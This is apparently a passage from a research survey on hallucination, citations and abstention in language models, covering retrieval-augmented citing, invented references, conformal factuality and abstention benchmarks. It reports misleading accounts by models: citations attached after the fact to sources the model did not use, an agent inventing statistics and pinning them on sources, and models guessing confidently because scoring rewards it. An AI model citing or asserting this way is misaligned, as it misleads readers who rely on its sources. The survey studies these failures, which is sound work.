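A system can also write the answer first and look for support afterwards. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from its parameters, then attached the best-matching retrieved passage to each sentence. Citation recall fell to 26.7% on ASQA and 15.5% on ELI5. Many of the sentences were correct but didn't closely match any retrieved passage.

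That comparison changes two things at once, because the model that cited afterwards had also written without documents. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) separates them by taking answers that Llama 3.1 had written from retrieved passages, removing the citations and having a much smaller model add new ones. Precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%, while recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%. Citing afterwards is therefore a reasonable option if the model wrote from the documents. It is also easy to add to an existing system. In *MedCite* (2025), for example, the prompt contains one medical statement and a set of documents, and the model only has to return the numbers of the documents that support the statement.

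The remaining option is to decide what the sources support before writing anything. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, published a system of this kind in July 2026. It uses two models:

1. A mapping model reads the question and five retrieved documents, lists the points that the documents can support, and records which documents support each point.
2. The system drops documents that support none of the points. If there are no points left, it declines to answer.
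3. A writing model turns each point into a sentence and attaches the documents recorded for it.

For the question "Who wrote The Sound of Silence?", the map links the point that Paul Simon wrote the song to a document that states this. The map fixes the content and the citation before the writing model produces the answer, so the model determines only the wording.

Yan and colleagues argue that the map rules out many possible mistakes. With n documents, a claim can cite any of 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so there are (2ⁿ − 1)ᵐ ways to assign citations to m claims. For five documents and four claims, that is 923,521 ways, and the map leaves one. However, the mapping model still has to find the right assignment, so the formula only shows that the choice is made there. An experiment gives better evidence that the map helps. When the researchers removed the map but kept the documents it had selected,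 a small writing model's overall score on ASQA fell from 69.9 to 52.6.

They also tested the mapping model with two commercial models as writers. ExpertQA, the second question set in the table, consists of questions from specialists.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with CAGE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported facts (ASQA) | 38.0% | 7.2% | 40.9% | 5.8% |
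| Answers with any unsupported fact (ASQA) | 62.7% | 15.5% | 83.5% | 18.9% |
| Citation score (ASQA) | 70.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 94.5 |
| Citation score (ExpertQA) | 49.8 | 89.2 | 53.8 | 90.9 |
| Correctness score (ASQA) | 66.2 | 61.4 | 70.5 | 65.3 |
| Correctness score (ExpertQA) | 46.7 | 32.9 | 47.7 | 36.7 |

The gain in support is large, but both models gave fewer correct answers, and GPT-5.5's correctness score on ExpertQA fell by nearly a third. The overall score that Yan and colleagues use obscures this loss because it averages correctness with citation quality and the decision to answer or refuse. Part of the loss comes from the mapping model, which failed to keep the supporting evidence in 15.4% of cases. The writing model doesn't receive the omitted evidence, so it can't restore it.

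"Unsupported" here means that an entailment model found no support for a statement in the five documents. Some of the facts that CAGE removed were probably true and came from the writing model's parameters, so removing them makes the answer better for some tasks and worse for others.

### References that do not exist

A model without a search tool must generate references from its parameters. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten small and mid-sized commercial models for papers on about 100 topics in four academic fields, then looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three scholarly databases. The share of references without a close match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

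Naser's matching rule scores each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title and 40 for the author names and year, and requires 80 points for a match. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the share of unmatched references to between 9.3% and 23.8%. An automated web check of 75 references that scored between the two thresholds found that 71 were real papers. Only 6% of the unmatched references resembled nothing in the databases. Most of the failures were therefore distorted versions of real references, which a determined reader could often trace.

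About 42% of all references had no match, but this rate may also be too low because it probably includes prompts in which the models only had to choose papers from a supplied list. The rate was 55% when models had to name "seminal and foundational" papers and 74% when they had to name "recent and influential" ones, and every model did worse on the recent papers. Rates also varied by field, from 26.6% in AI research to 50.1% in structural engineering, where less of the literature is freely available online.

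In Naser's study, the models invented no references in 3,030 answers to prompts that told them not to cite papers. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause invented references, but this result can't show what a model does when a user doesn't mention references.

An easy way to test whether a reference exists is to check whether several models give the same title. Of the titles that three or more models gave, 95.6% had a match, compared with only 16.5% of those that a single model gave. However, the test would favour famous papers and discard real but obscure ones. Half of the confirmed papers from each model had at least 359 citations, in fields where the median is between 50 and 100.

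### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search removes most invented references, as HalluHard's results show, but the answer can still misreport the works it finds. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) measured how often this happens in medical answers. It introduced SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and checks each one against the sources the answer gives. GPT-4 with web search did best, yet only 54% of its answers had support for every statement. More than 20% of its answers gave no sources, even though the prompt asked for them.

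Doctors reviewed 110 statements that SourceCheckup had marked as unsupported and agreed with the tool on 105 of them. This shows that the tool seldom marked supported statements in GPT-4's answers as unsupported, but the review did not measure how many unsupported statements it missed. The results are out of date because search tools and models have improved greatly since early 2024.

A model sometimes produces a claim without using a source, then adds a citation that fits it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They distinguish a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source the model also used to produce the statement. They reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

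Later experiments with better controls found lower rates. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage the model hadn't cited and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer and cited the plot summary.

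The citation moved to the altered passage for about 14% of claims on one set of Wikipedia questions, 15% on another and 9% on a third, but for only 3% on questions about web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also showed why such tests need a control. When they added the words to a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere, the model cited that passage again in 79% to 90% of cases. It did so every time without the added words, so the words did not cause the high rate. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall.

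These results show that a few matching words can be enough for a model to cite a passage, but not where the original answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested that more directly. They chose a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it had answered from its parameters. Six open models did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of claims. In the four largest, at least 89% of those claims still carried a citation, though no passage now contained the original fact.

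For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years to 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century, perhaps because an absurd date is easier to reject. The rate could also differ for unaltered pages. Abbas and colleagues also found that an entailment model was no better than chance at identifying the claims that came from the parameters.

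If a model produces a claim from its training and then cites a page that confirms it, the reader loses little, because they can still check the claim against the page. But the model may also produce a false claim this way and cite whichever passage most resembles it. Even a poor match may reassure readers, as the random links did in the trust experiment.

### Where research agents lose support

Research agents add more steps where a citation can go wrong. Many consist of several agents, each a model with its own task. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator plans the work and assembles the final report. A fact may go through several rewrites before a user reads it, and each rewrite has to preserve both the fact and its source.

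Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August 2026, traced errors through three open-source systems on 20 research requests. They started with a sentence in the final report that its citations didn't support, and compared it with everything the last agent had received. If that agent had reported its input accurately and kept the citations, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the input, and continued until they found the fault. They sorted faults into four types:

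- **Hallucination:** the agent's input doesn't fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence relies on material that reached the agent without a citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, but the agent left it out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

| System | Citation recall of the final reports | Errors that began at the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
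|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent (ModelScope) | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were lost or incomplete citations for material the system had found. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page, which is useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, had a more serious problem. Its orchestrator repeatedly made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it.

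The share of errors traced to the orchestrator doesn't show how often the other agents made mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from each agent in AI-Q and found mistakes in 70.8% of the researcher's and 30.9% of the orchestrator's. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the final report. The tracing method also works backwards and stops at the first fault, so if the orchestrator miscites a note that was already wrong, the error is traced to the orchestrator.

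Agents made far fewer mistakes when they condensed one document at a time. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts it took from single pages, but in 62.0% of sentences when it summarised all the results of a search together. Agents seem to lose track of which source supports which fact when they combine documents, although the less accurate agents in these systems also ran on weaker models.

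Two small changes to AI-Q each raised citation recall from about 64.5% to just under 70% on 50 requests, without lowering a separate score for report quality. One replaced the notes from AI-Q's researcher component with the original extracts, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Using the extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the five-point gain is promising but uncertain. The broad pattern in the diagnosis is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the judge model that produced it matched the human verdict on only 76% of 50 sentences.

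### What retrieval costs

Searching takes time and money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. It measured the tokens used per correct response, counting each input token as a quarter of an output token and each search as 500 tokens. Search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but doubled the tokens per correct response from 382 to 765. An OpenAI research agent from 2025 used about 38,900 tokens per correct response.

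In tests that let OpenAI's o4-mini search repeatedly, its accuracy rose sharply with the first search, peaked at around seven searches and then levelled off, while the cost kept rising. A user who waits for twenty searches will usually get no better an answer than they would after seven.

Answers that use retrieval also depend on the quality of the pages found, as with the inflation figure from someone's reading notes. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested an extreme case by changing the correct answer in one passage to a plausible wrong one and placing that passage among four others that contained no answer. Telling small models to abstain did not solve the problem. A model that uses only the supplied text has no basis for rejecting a false statement if nothing else in the text contradicts it.

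Answers based on retrieved documents can also cover less. In the ALCE tests, ChatGPT's answers to "how" and "why" questions covered 18.6% of the expected points without retrieval and 12.0% when it wrote from five passages. Irrelevant passages easily distracted it. An expert evaluation, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), found a similar effect in medical answers when the retriever found evidence for essential points but GPT-4o didn't cite it. The share of those points in the answers fell from 63.2% without retrieval to 58.8% with it. When GPT-4o did cite the evidence, the share rose from 63.7% to 66.8%.

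The smaller Llama 3.1 fell further, from 46.7% to 39.4%, when the retriever missed the evidence altogether. Both models apparently left out correct points that they would have included without retrieval. A patient reading such an answer sees good links beside every sentence and no sign that something important is missing.

### When the retrieved pages are not enough

Retrieved text can also lead a model to answer when it should abstain. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to construct a plausible, definitive answer to the question. A page that names only the designer of the Forth Bridge is relevant to a question about when the bridge opened, but it isn't sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 examples, even though it wasn't given the correct answers.

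Models abstained less often once they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval and only 18.6% with it, while GPT-4o's rate fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that has found the answer should give it. But Joren and colleagues found that when the context was insufficient, every model often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They suggest that having any text may make a model more confident, even if the text doesn't contain the answer.

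Those models date from 2024, but the newer study by Xie and colleagues found a smaller effect in the same direction. With search, the average rate of correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the fall came from one small model, Hermes 3, whose rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points. Models abstained more often when the search results included a page stating that the answer was unknown or the question was mistaken. Such pages are rare because few people write about questions that have no known answer.

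A model that declined whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases, because their parameters supplied the missing information or the text helped them interpret the question. They therefore used both the model's confidence and the judgement of whether the context was sufficient to decide when to answer, which raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 10%.

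A direct instruction can also help. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a prompt that instructed models to reply "No answer" if the documents lacked the evidence. Given several documents, Llama 3.1 correctly chose whether to answer or abstain 83% of the time.

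## Abstaining, hedging and saying less

Telling a system to reply "No answer" helps only if it can detect when its evidence is too weak. Whether the evidence is too weak depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. In a long answer, the system can also drop or soften a doubtful claim and keep the rest.

### When answering pays

Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer, gives nothing for "I don't know" and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

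expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so a model should answer only if its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence, p, is above the threshold, t. A 50% threshold corresponds to a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a 75% threshold to 3 points and a 90% threshold to 9.

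Ordinary right-or-wrong grading doesn't penalize wrong answers, so a guess's expected score equals its probability of being correct. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, which earns zero. Picking a birthday at random from 365 days earns an average of 1/365 of a point. If wrong answers lost one point, the same guess would lose 0.995 points on average.

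Kalai and colleagues want benchmark designers to adopt the penalty for wrong answers and state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. They argue that on nearly every leaderboard, a model that always guesses would outrank one with the same knowledge that admits uncertainty, and that a few extra hallucination tests won't change this. They would therefore change the established tests, including SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. Some entrance exams in India and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties.

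If questions don't state the confidence threshold for answering, no single model will be best in general, because a model that answers more often tends to do better when the penalty for wrong answers is low and worse when it is high. If every question states its threshold, one model can do best on all of them by answering only when its confidence meets that threshold.

A test can also penalize wrong answers without telling the systems being tested, to measure how often they abstain by default. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) does this with retrieval products as they are sold. It deducts four points for a wrong answer, so answering improves the expected score only when the answer is more than 80% likely to be correct.

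### Objections to the reform

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that better scoring can't teach a model when to abstain, because a model can't detect that its text lacks a basis. A reward would only teach it to produce "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Gemma and Claude have internal features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when the models go on to answer an unsolvable one. But these signals are imperfect, and no scoring rule will stop a model from giving a wrong answer it has high confidence in.

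*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that leading models rarely abstain, even when wrong answers carry a heavy penalty. It tested 11 models on school maths, medicine and graduate-level science, telling them that they could abstain and that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty made almost no difference. With a 100-point penalty, a model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains would lose an average of 9.1 points per question, while a model that never answered would lose nothing.

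Stating a threshold therefore won't be enough to make existing models follow it. The result still fits the argument for reform, that years of training and selection on right-or-wrong scores taught models to guess. The scores can also affect training directly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that some developers train models on questions from benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A reply without the right number earns zero, whether the model guessed or declined.

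Mohamadi and colleagues built the penalty into the training of a small Qwen model. Larger penalties reduced its wrong answers on hard maths problems, but also its right answers. With no penalty, the model got about 89% right and 11.4% wrong. A one-point penalty reduced wrong answers to 6.25% and lowered right answers only slightly, to 87.6%. With a ten-point penalty, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a 20-point penalty abstained on everything. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining could reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance.

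Another option is to ask the same model again whenever it abstains. On the logic puzzles, this raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%.

A model also needs a way to abstain. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave models an incomplete memory that contained an outdated, wrong number. The leading models never gave a wrong number confidently when they could reply in free text. When the software required a number and offered no way to decline, they returned the outdated one in 72% to 100% of cases. Many AI agents pass their answers through required fields like this, so a badly designed form could prevent a model from abstaining even if it was trained to.

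### The rule for single claims

A system can apply the threshold to each claim separately, so that it doesn't withhold a whole biography because one date is doubtful. Suppose a draft contains ten claims with accurate confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The expected number of true claims is the sum of these confidences, 7.04.

| Claims kept | Number kept | Expected true | Expected false | Expected precision | Chance that all are true |
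|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 7.04 | 2.96 | 70% | 1.5% |
| Above 0.5 | 7 | 5.84 | 1.16 | 83% | 26% |
| Above 0.75 | 5 | 4.54 | 0.46 | 91% | 61% |
| Above 0.9 | 2 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 97% | 94% |

A threshold of 0.75 raises expected precision from 70% to 91%. The confidences of the five deleted claims add up to 2.5, so deleting them removes an expected 2.5 true claims and 2.5 false ones. This is worthwhile if a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good. If each true claim scores 1 and each false one −3, the expected score is −1.8 for the full draft and 3.2 for the shortened one.

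The last column assumes that errors are independent. Even with a precision of 91%, the shortened answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one false claim. Reducing that chance below 10% would require cutting the answer to only two claims.

A single threshold for deleting claims won't suit every claim, because a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong opening date for a bridge. Readers also can't see that a claim has been deleted. Someone who asked about a judge's career may get an accurate biography that lacks the appointment date they wanted, with no sign that the system had a date and left it out.

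### Removing claims under a statistical guarantee

The table relies on accurate confidence scores, which real systems seldom have. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose a cutoff that works even if the scores are poor. Their method, conformal factuality, uses a set of test questions to find out how strict the cutoff has to be:

1. The model answers n calibration questions, and the system splits each answer into claims and gives every claim a confidence score.
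2. People or an automatic checker mark each claim as true or false.
3. For each answer, the system finds the lowest cutoff that would delete every false claim. This is the score of the false claim with the highest confidence.
4. The system sorts these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of answers that the developer will allow to contain a false claim.
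5. In every new answer, the system deletes the claims that score at or below the chosen cutoff and joins the rest into a text.

The method guarantees at least a 1 − α probability that the new answer will contain no false claims. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α is 10%. The system picks the 90th-lowest cutoff. The new answer also has a cutoff that would delete all its false claims, but its value is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, this cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen cutoff, in which case the system deletes every false claim.

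In tests with GPT-4, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% for FActScore biographies, from 78% to 93% for questions from a search engine, and from 75% to 95% for maths problems. The answers kept most of their claims. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but when false claims get high scores, the cutoff has to rise and so removes more true claims.

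The guarantee depends on the new questions resembling the calibration questions. A cutoff chosen on biographies of famous people does not guarantee accuracy on rare diseases. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so a system could meet a 90% target while being right about capital cities 99% of the time and about tax law only 60% of the time. Finally, a statement counts as "true" if the people or checker in step 2 accepted it, even if they were wrong.

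An empty answer counts as correct, which inflates a filter's score. Suppose a filter leaves 60 of 100 answers empty, and 32 of the other 40 contain only true claims. The filter would score 92%, but only 80% of the non-empty answers would be free of errors. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the share of answers that aren't empty and measures factuality among those alone. It also checks whether the filtered text still contains enough information to answer the question.

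The researchers tested the method on open models given reference text with each question. At strict targets, the filter often left answers empty or with very little content. The guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the calibration set and when they added distracting material. Small entailment models scored claims at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

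*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found the same trade-off with questions that require evidence from several documents. In all six combinations of model and question set, a stricter target produced more fully supported answers by keeping fewer claims, and some settings left many answers empty. A method that only deletes claims can't supply the right answer if the draft doesn't contain it.

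### Stating confidence in words

A system can also keep a doubtful claim but mark it as uncertain, for example by writing that the Forth Bridge "probably opened in 1894". The reader still gets the information and has a reason to check it. Exact probabilities can sound absurd. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a sentence that states someone's birthday with a certainty of 1/365. Phrases such as "probably" and "I'm not sure" sound more natural, but readers may take them to mean different probabilities.

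Stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims a system gives with 80% confidence are true. But calibration isn't enough. Suppose a system states 70% confidence in each of the ten claims in the example above. It is well calibrated, because about seven are true, but a reader can't tell the nearly certain claim from the one that is probably false. A system that writes "may" in every sentence has the same fault. Such hedges can also make errors harder to count, since it is hard to refute a statement that a bridge may have opened in 1894.

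Models tend to be overconfident. Mohsin and colleagues report that when a model assigns an answer a 90% probability, the answer is right much less than 90% of the time. If every confidence in the ten-claim example were ten percentage points too high, the 0.75 threshold would keep the same five claims, but their precision would be 81% instead of 91%.

Readers may ignore even an accurate hedge. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment didn't reduce trust, but it applied to everything the assistant wrote. A hedge on one sentence is more informative because it shows readers where to start checking. The experiment didn't test whether people respond to hedges of that kind.

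### Replacing a detail with a vaguer statement

Sometimes a model is uncertain about a detail but confident about something more general. It may be uncertain whether the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 or 1894, but in either case the bridge opened in the 1890s. A vaguer statement that follows from a specific one is always at least as likely to be true. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses this fact in a method called Selective Abstraction.

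The model first writes an answer as usual, splits it into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. For every claim below the threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions, ending with no claim at all, and scores those too. For the bridge, the versions might run from "opened in 1894" to "opened in the 1890s" to "opened in the nineteenth century". The system picks the most specific version above the threshold, and the model joins the chosen versions into a new text.

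Goren and colleagues illustrate the benefit of saying less with an error from the 2023 launch of Google's Bard chatbot. Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope had taken pictures of such planets, so the sentence would have been true and still informative without the claim that they were the first.

To measure how much information an answer loses, they count how far each claim narrows down the possibilities:

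I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of all entities of that type)

The Wikidata database lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The formula assigns 0.39 units of information to "born in London" and 0.28 to "born in England." Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim would keep none.

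The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on 183 biographies and 76 questions about other subjects. They plotted the share of wrong claims against the amount of information kept and compared the areas under the curves. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of detail. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

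Much of this gain comes from rewriting claims one by one. Selective Abstraction was on average only 7% to 8% better than simply asking the models to revise each uncertain claim, without the ordered series of versions, and it was slightly worse for one model's biographies. Both methods were more reliable than asking a model to adjust its level of detail as it wrote. At the same level of information, answers written that way had error rates averaging 12 percentage points higher than Selective Abstraction's for biographies and about 10 points higher for the other questions.

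The checker may account for part of the improvement. It marked a claim as wrong if it found no evidence in Wikipedia, and evidence for a vague claim is usually easier to find. On 500 hand-labelled claims, about 92% of those the checker accepted were correct, and it accepted about 90% of the correct ones.

Goren and colleagues also offer a way to choose the threshold from a calibration set. Their method limits the share of claims that are wrong, while conformal factuality limits the share of answers with any false claim. With a chosen probability, the share of wrong claims should exceed the target by no more than a small margin. In the tests, the actual share was usually close to the target but varied, partly because the calibration sets were small.

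Selective Abstraction still fails when the model assigns high confidence to a false claim, and it takes longer than writing a normal answer. It can also remove the detail the reader needed. For example, "Take a small dose" may be true, but it doesn't tell a patient how much to take. In the researchers' comparison, human and automatic judges generally preferred the vaguer answers to the originals, though how strongly depended on the model.

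### Separating exploration from commitment

Selective Abstraction edits an answer after the model has written it. Reasoning models make it possible to filter out doubtful claims earlier, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Normally, even doubtful steps can influence the answer. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Calibration-Aware Generation, which trains models to explore freely in their reasoning but base their answers only on the parts they consider reliable.

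To create training examples, the researchers collected a model's reasoning and answers, split each reasoning step into claims and checked the claims with a search engine. They labelled a step "reliable" if the share of its claims that were supported reached a set threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrote each answer to remove or weaken anything that came from an unreliable step. The researchers trained the model on about 5,000 questions to produce the reasoning, the labels and the cautious answer in one pass. They then trained smaller models on those models' own answers, using a larger model to guide the training.

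After training, the model labels its steps by estimating their reliability from what it learned. It doesn't search the web to do this, so the method can't guarantee that the labels are accurate.

The table gives average scores on five sets of long factual questions. The score is an F1 measure like VERISCORE's.

| Model | Original | With abstention | With Calibration-Aware Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
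| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

Blunt abstention reduced the scores by between a third and three-fifths, because a refused answer contains no supported claims. Calibration-Aware Generation raised the scores by 5 to 10 points. The labels affected the answers, which grew longer when the researchers changed unreliable labels to reliable and shorter when they did the opposite.

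The method also shortened the three Qwen models' answers by 56% to 63% and cut generation time by 21% to 37%. Luo and colleagues regard this as a gain in efficiency, but the shortening makes it harder to assess their claim that the answers stay equally informative. An F1 score gives no credit for supported claims beyond the number K, so an answer could lose many true details without its recall falling. They also used the same kind of automatic checker to create the labels and score the results, so the models may partly have learned what that checker accepts.

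In one test, on biographies written by Qwen3-8B, retrieving documents raised the score from 39.9 to 84.4, while Calibration-Aware Generation alone raised it to 49.6. Using both raised it to 88.2, so Calibration-Aware Generation can improve on retrieval alone but is a weak substitute for it.

### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Many leave out essential information. For example, a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram omits the dog's weight. The benchmark counts "I don't know", a caveat or a request for clarification as abstention.

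The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. They did well on questions with no known answer but often answered the other kinds as if nothing were wrong. Larger Llama models were hardly any better than smaller ones. When models abstained, they were usually right to, which suggests that needless refusals were the smaller problem. A stricter prompt can change that balance. In a test of only 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that telling GPT-4o to abstain when it lacked evidence stopped it from answering unanswerable questions but also made it decline 10% of the answerable ones.

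Newer models do much better on factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on hard questions in fields such as law, health and business. The net score rises by a point for each right answer and falls by a point for each wrong one, so answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than 50% likely to be right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 out of 100. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and abstained or gave a partial answer on 9%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, leading models scored only slightly above zero, and the current version is harder because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

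The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers. Fable 5.2's scores imply a rate of about 57%, while Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

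The ranking also depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With the nine-point penalty that corresponds to a 90% threshold, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, lower than a model that never answered. A user who needs that level of certainty might therefore prefer a model that answers fewer questions correctly but abstains more often.

### Whether reasoning helps

Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on questions with no answer, two reasoning models abstained on average 24% less often than the ordinary models from which developers had built them, even in maths and science. A larger reasoning budget made one of them more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention either didn't improve or got worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

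More recent studies have found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six open models with their reasoning versions on questions that lacked necessary information. The gap between how well models answered and how well they abstained was larger in the reasoning versions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

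Other evidence favours reasoning. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models stated better calibrated confidence than comparable models without reasoning, because they adjusted their confidence as they worked. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. But *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that longer reasoning made models more overconfident when they judged how sure experts were about statements on climate and health. Reasoning can't supply facts a model lacks, and reasoning models got 48.7% of these judgements right, compared with 89.3% for a system that could search.

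Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measure. Some measured models' stated confidence, while others counted how often models declined to answer, and a model that does well on the first test can still do badly on the second. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their intermediate steps but still gave a definite final answer. Training may explain this. The developers of the Tülu models published a version from each stage of post-training, and abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

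Instructions can offset some of the effect. For AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a prompt describing the situations in which a model shouldn't answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often, without many more needless refusals. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models ignored stated penalties, but all their questions had answers, so a model had to estimate its own chance of being right. The AbstentionBench prompt instead listed faults to look for in a question. It is apparently easier for a model to detect that a question lacks a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight, than that its own answer is probably wrong.

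## Changing how the model picks its next words

Abstention methods remove or soften doubtful claims. Decoding methods act earlier, when the system picks each token, to keep such claims out of the draft. Some only limit how random the choice is, while others change the model's scores so that a different token can rank highest.

### From scores to a choice

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

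P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, which controls randomness. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. At a temperature of zero, the system always picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

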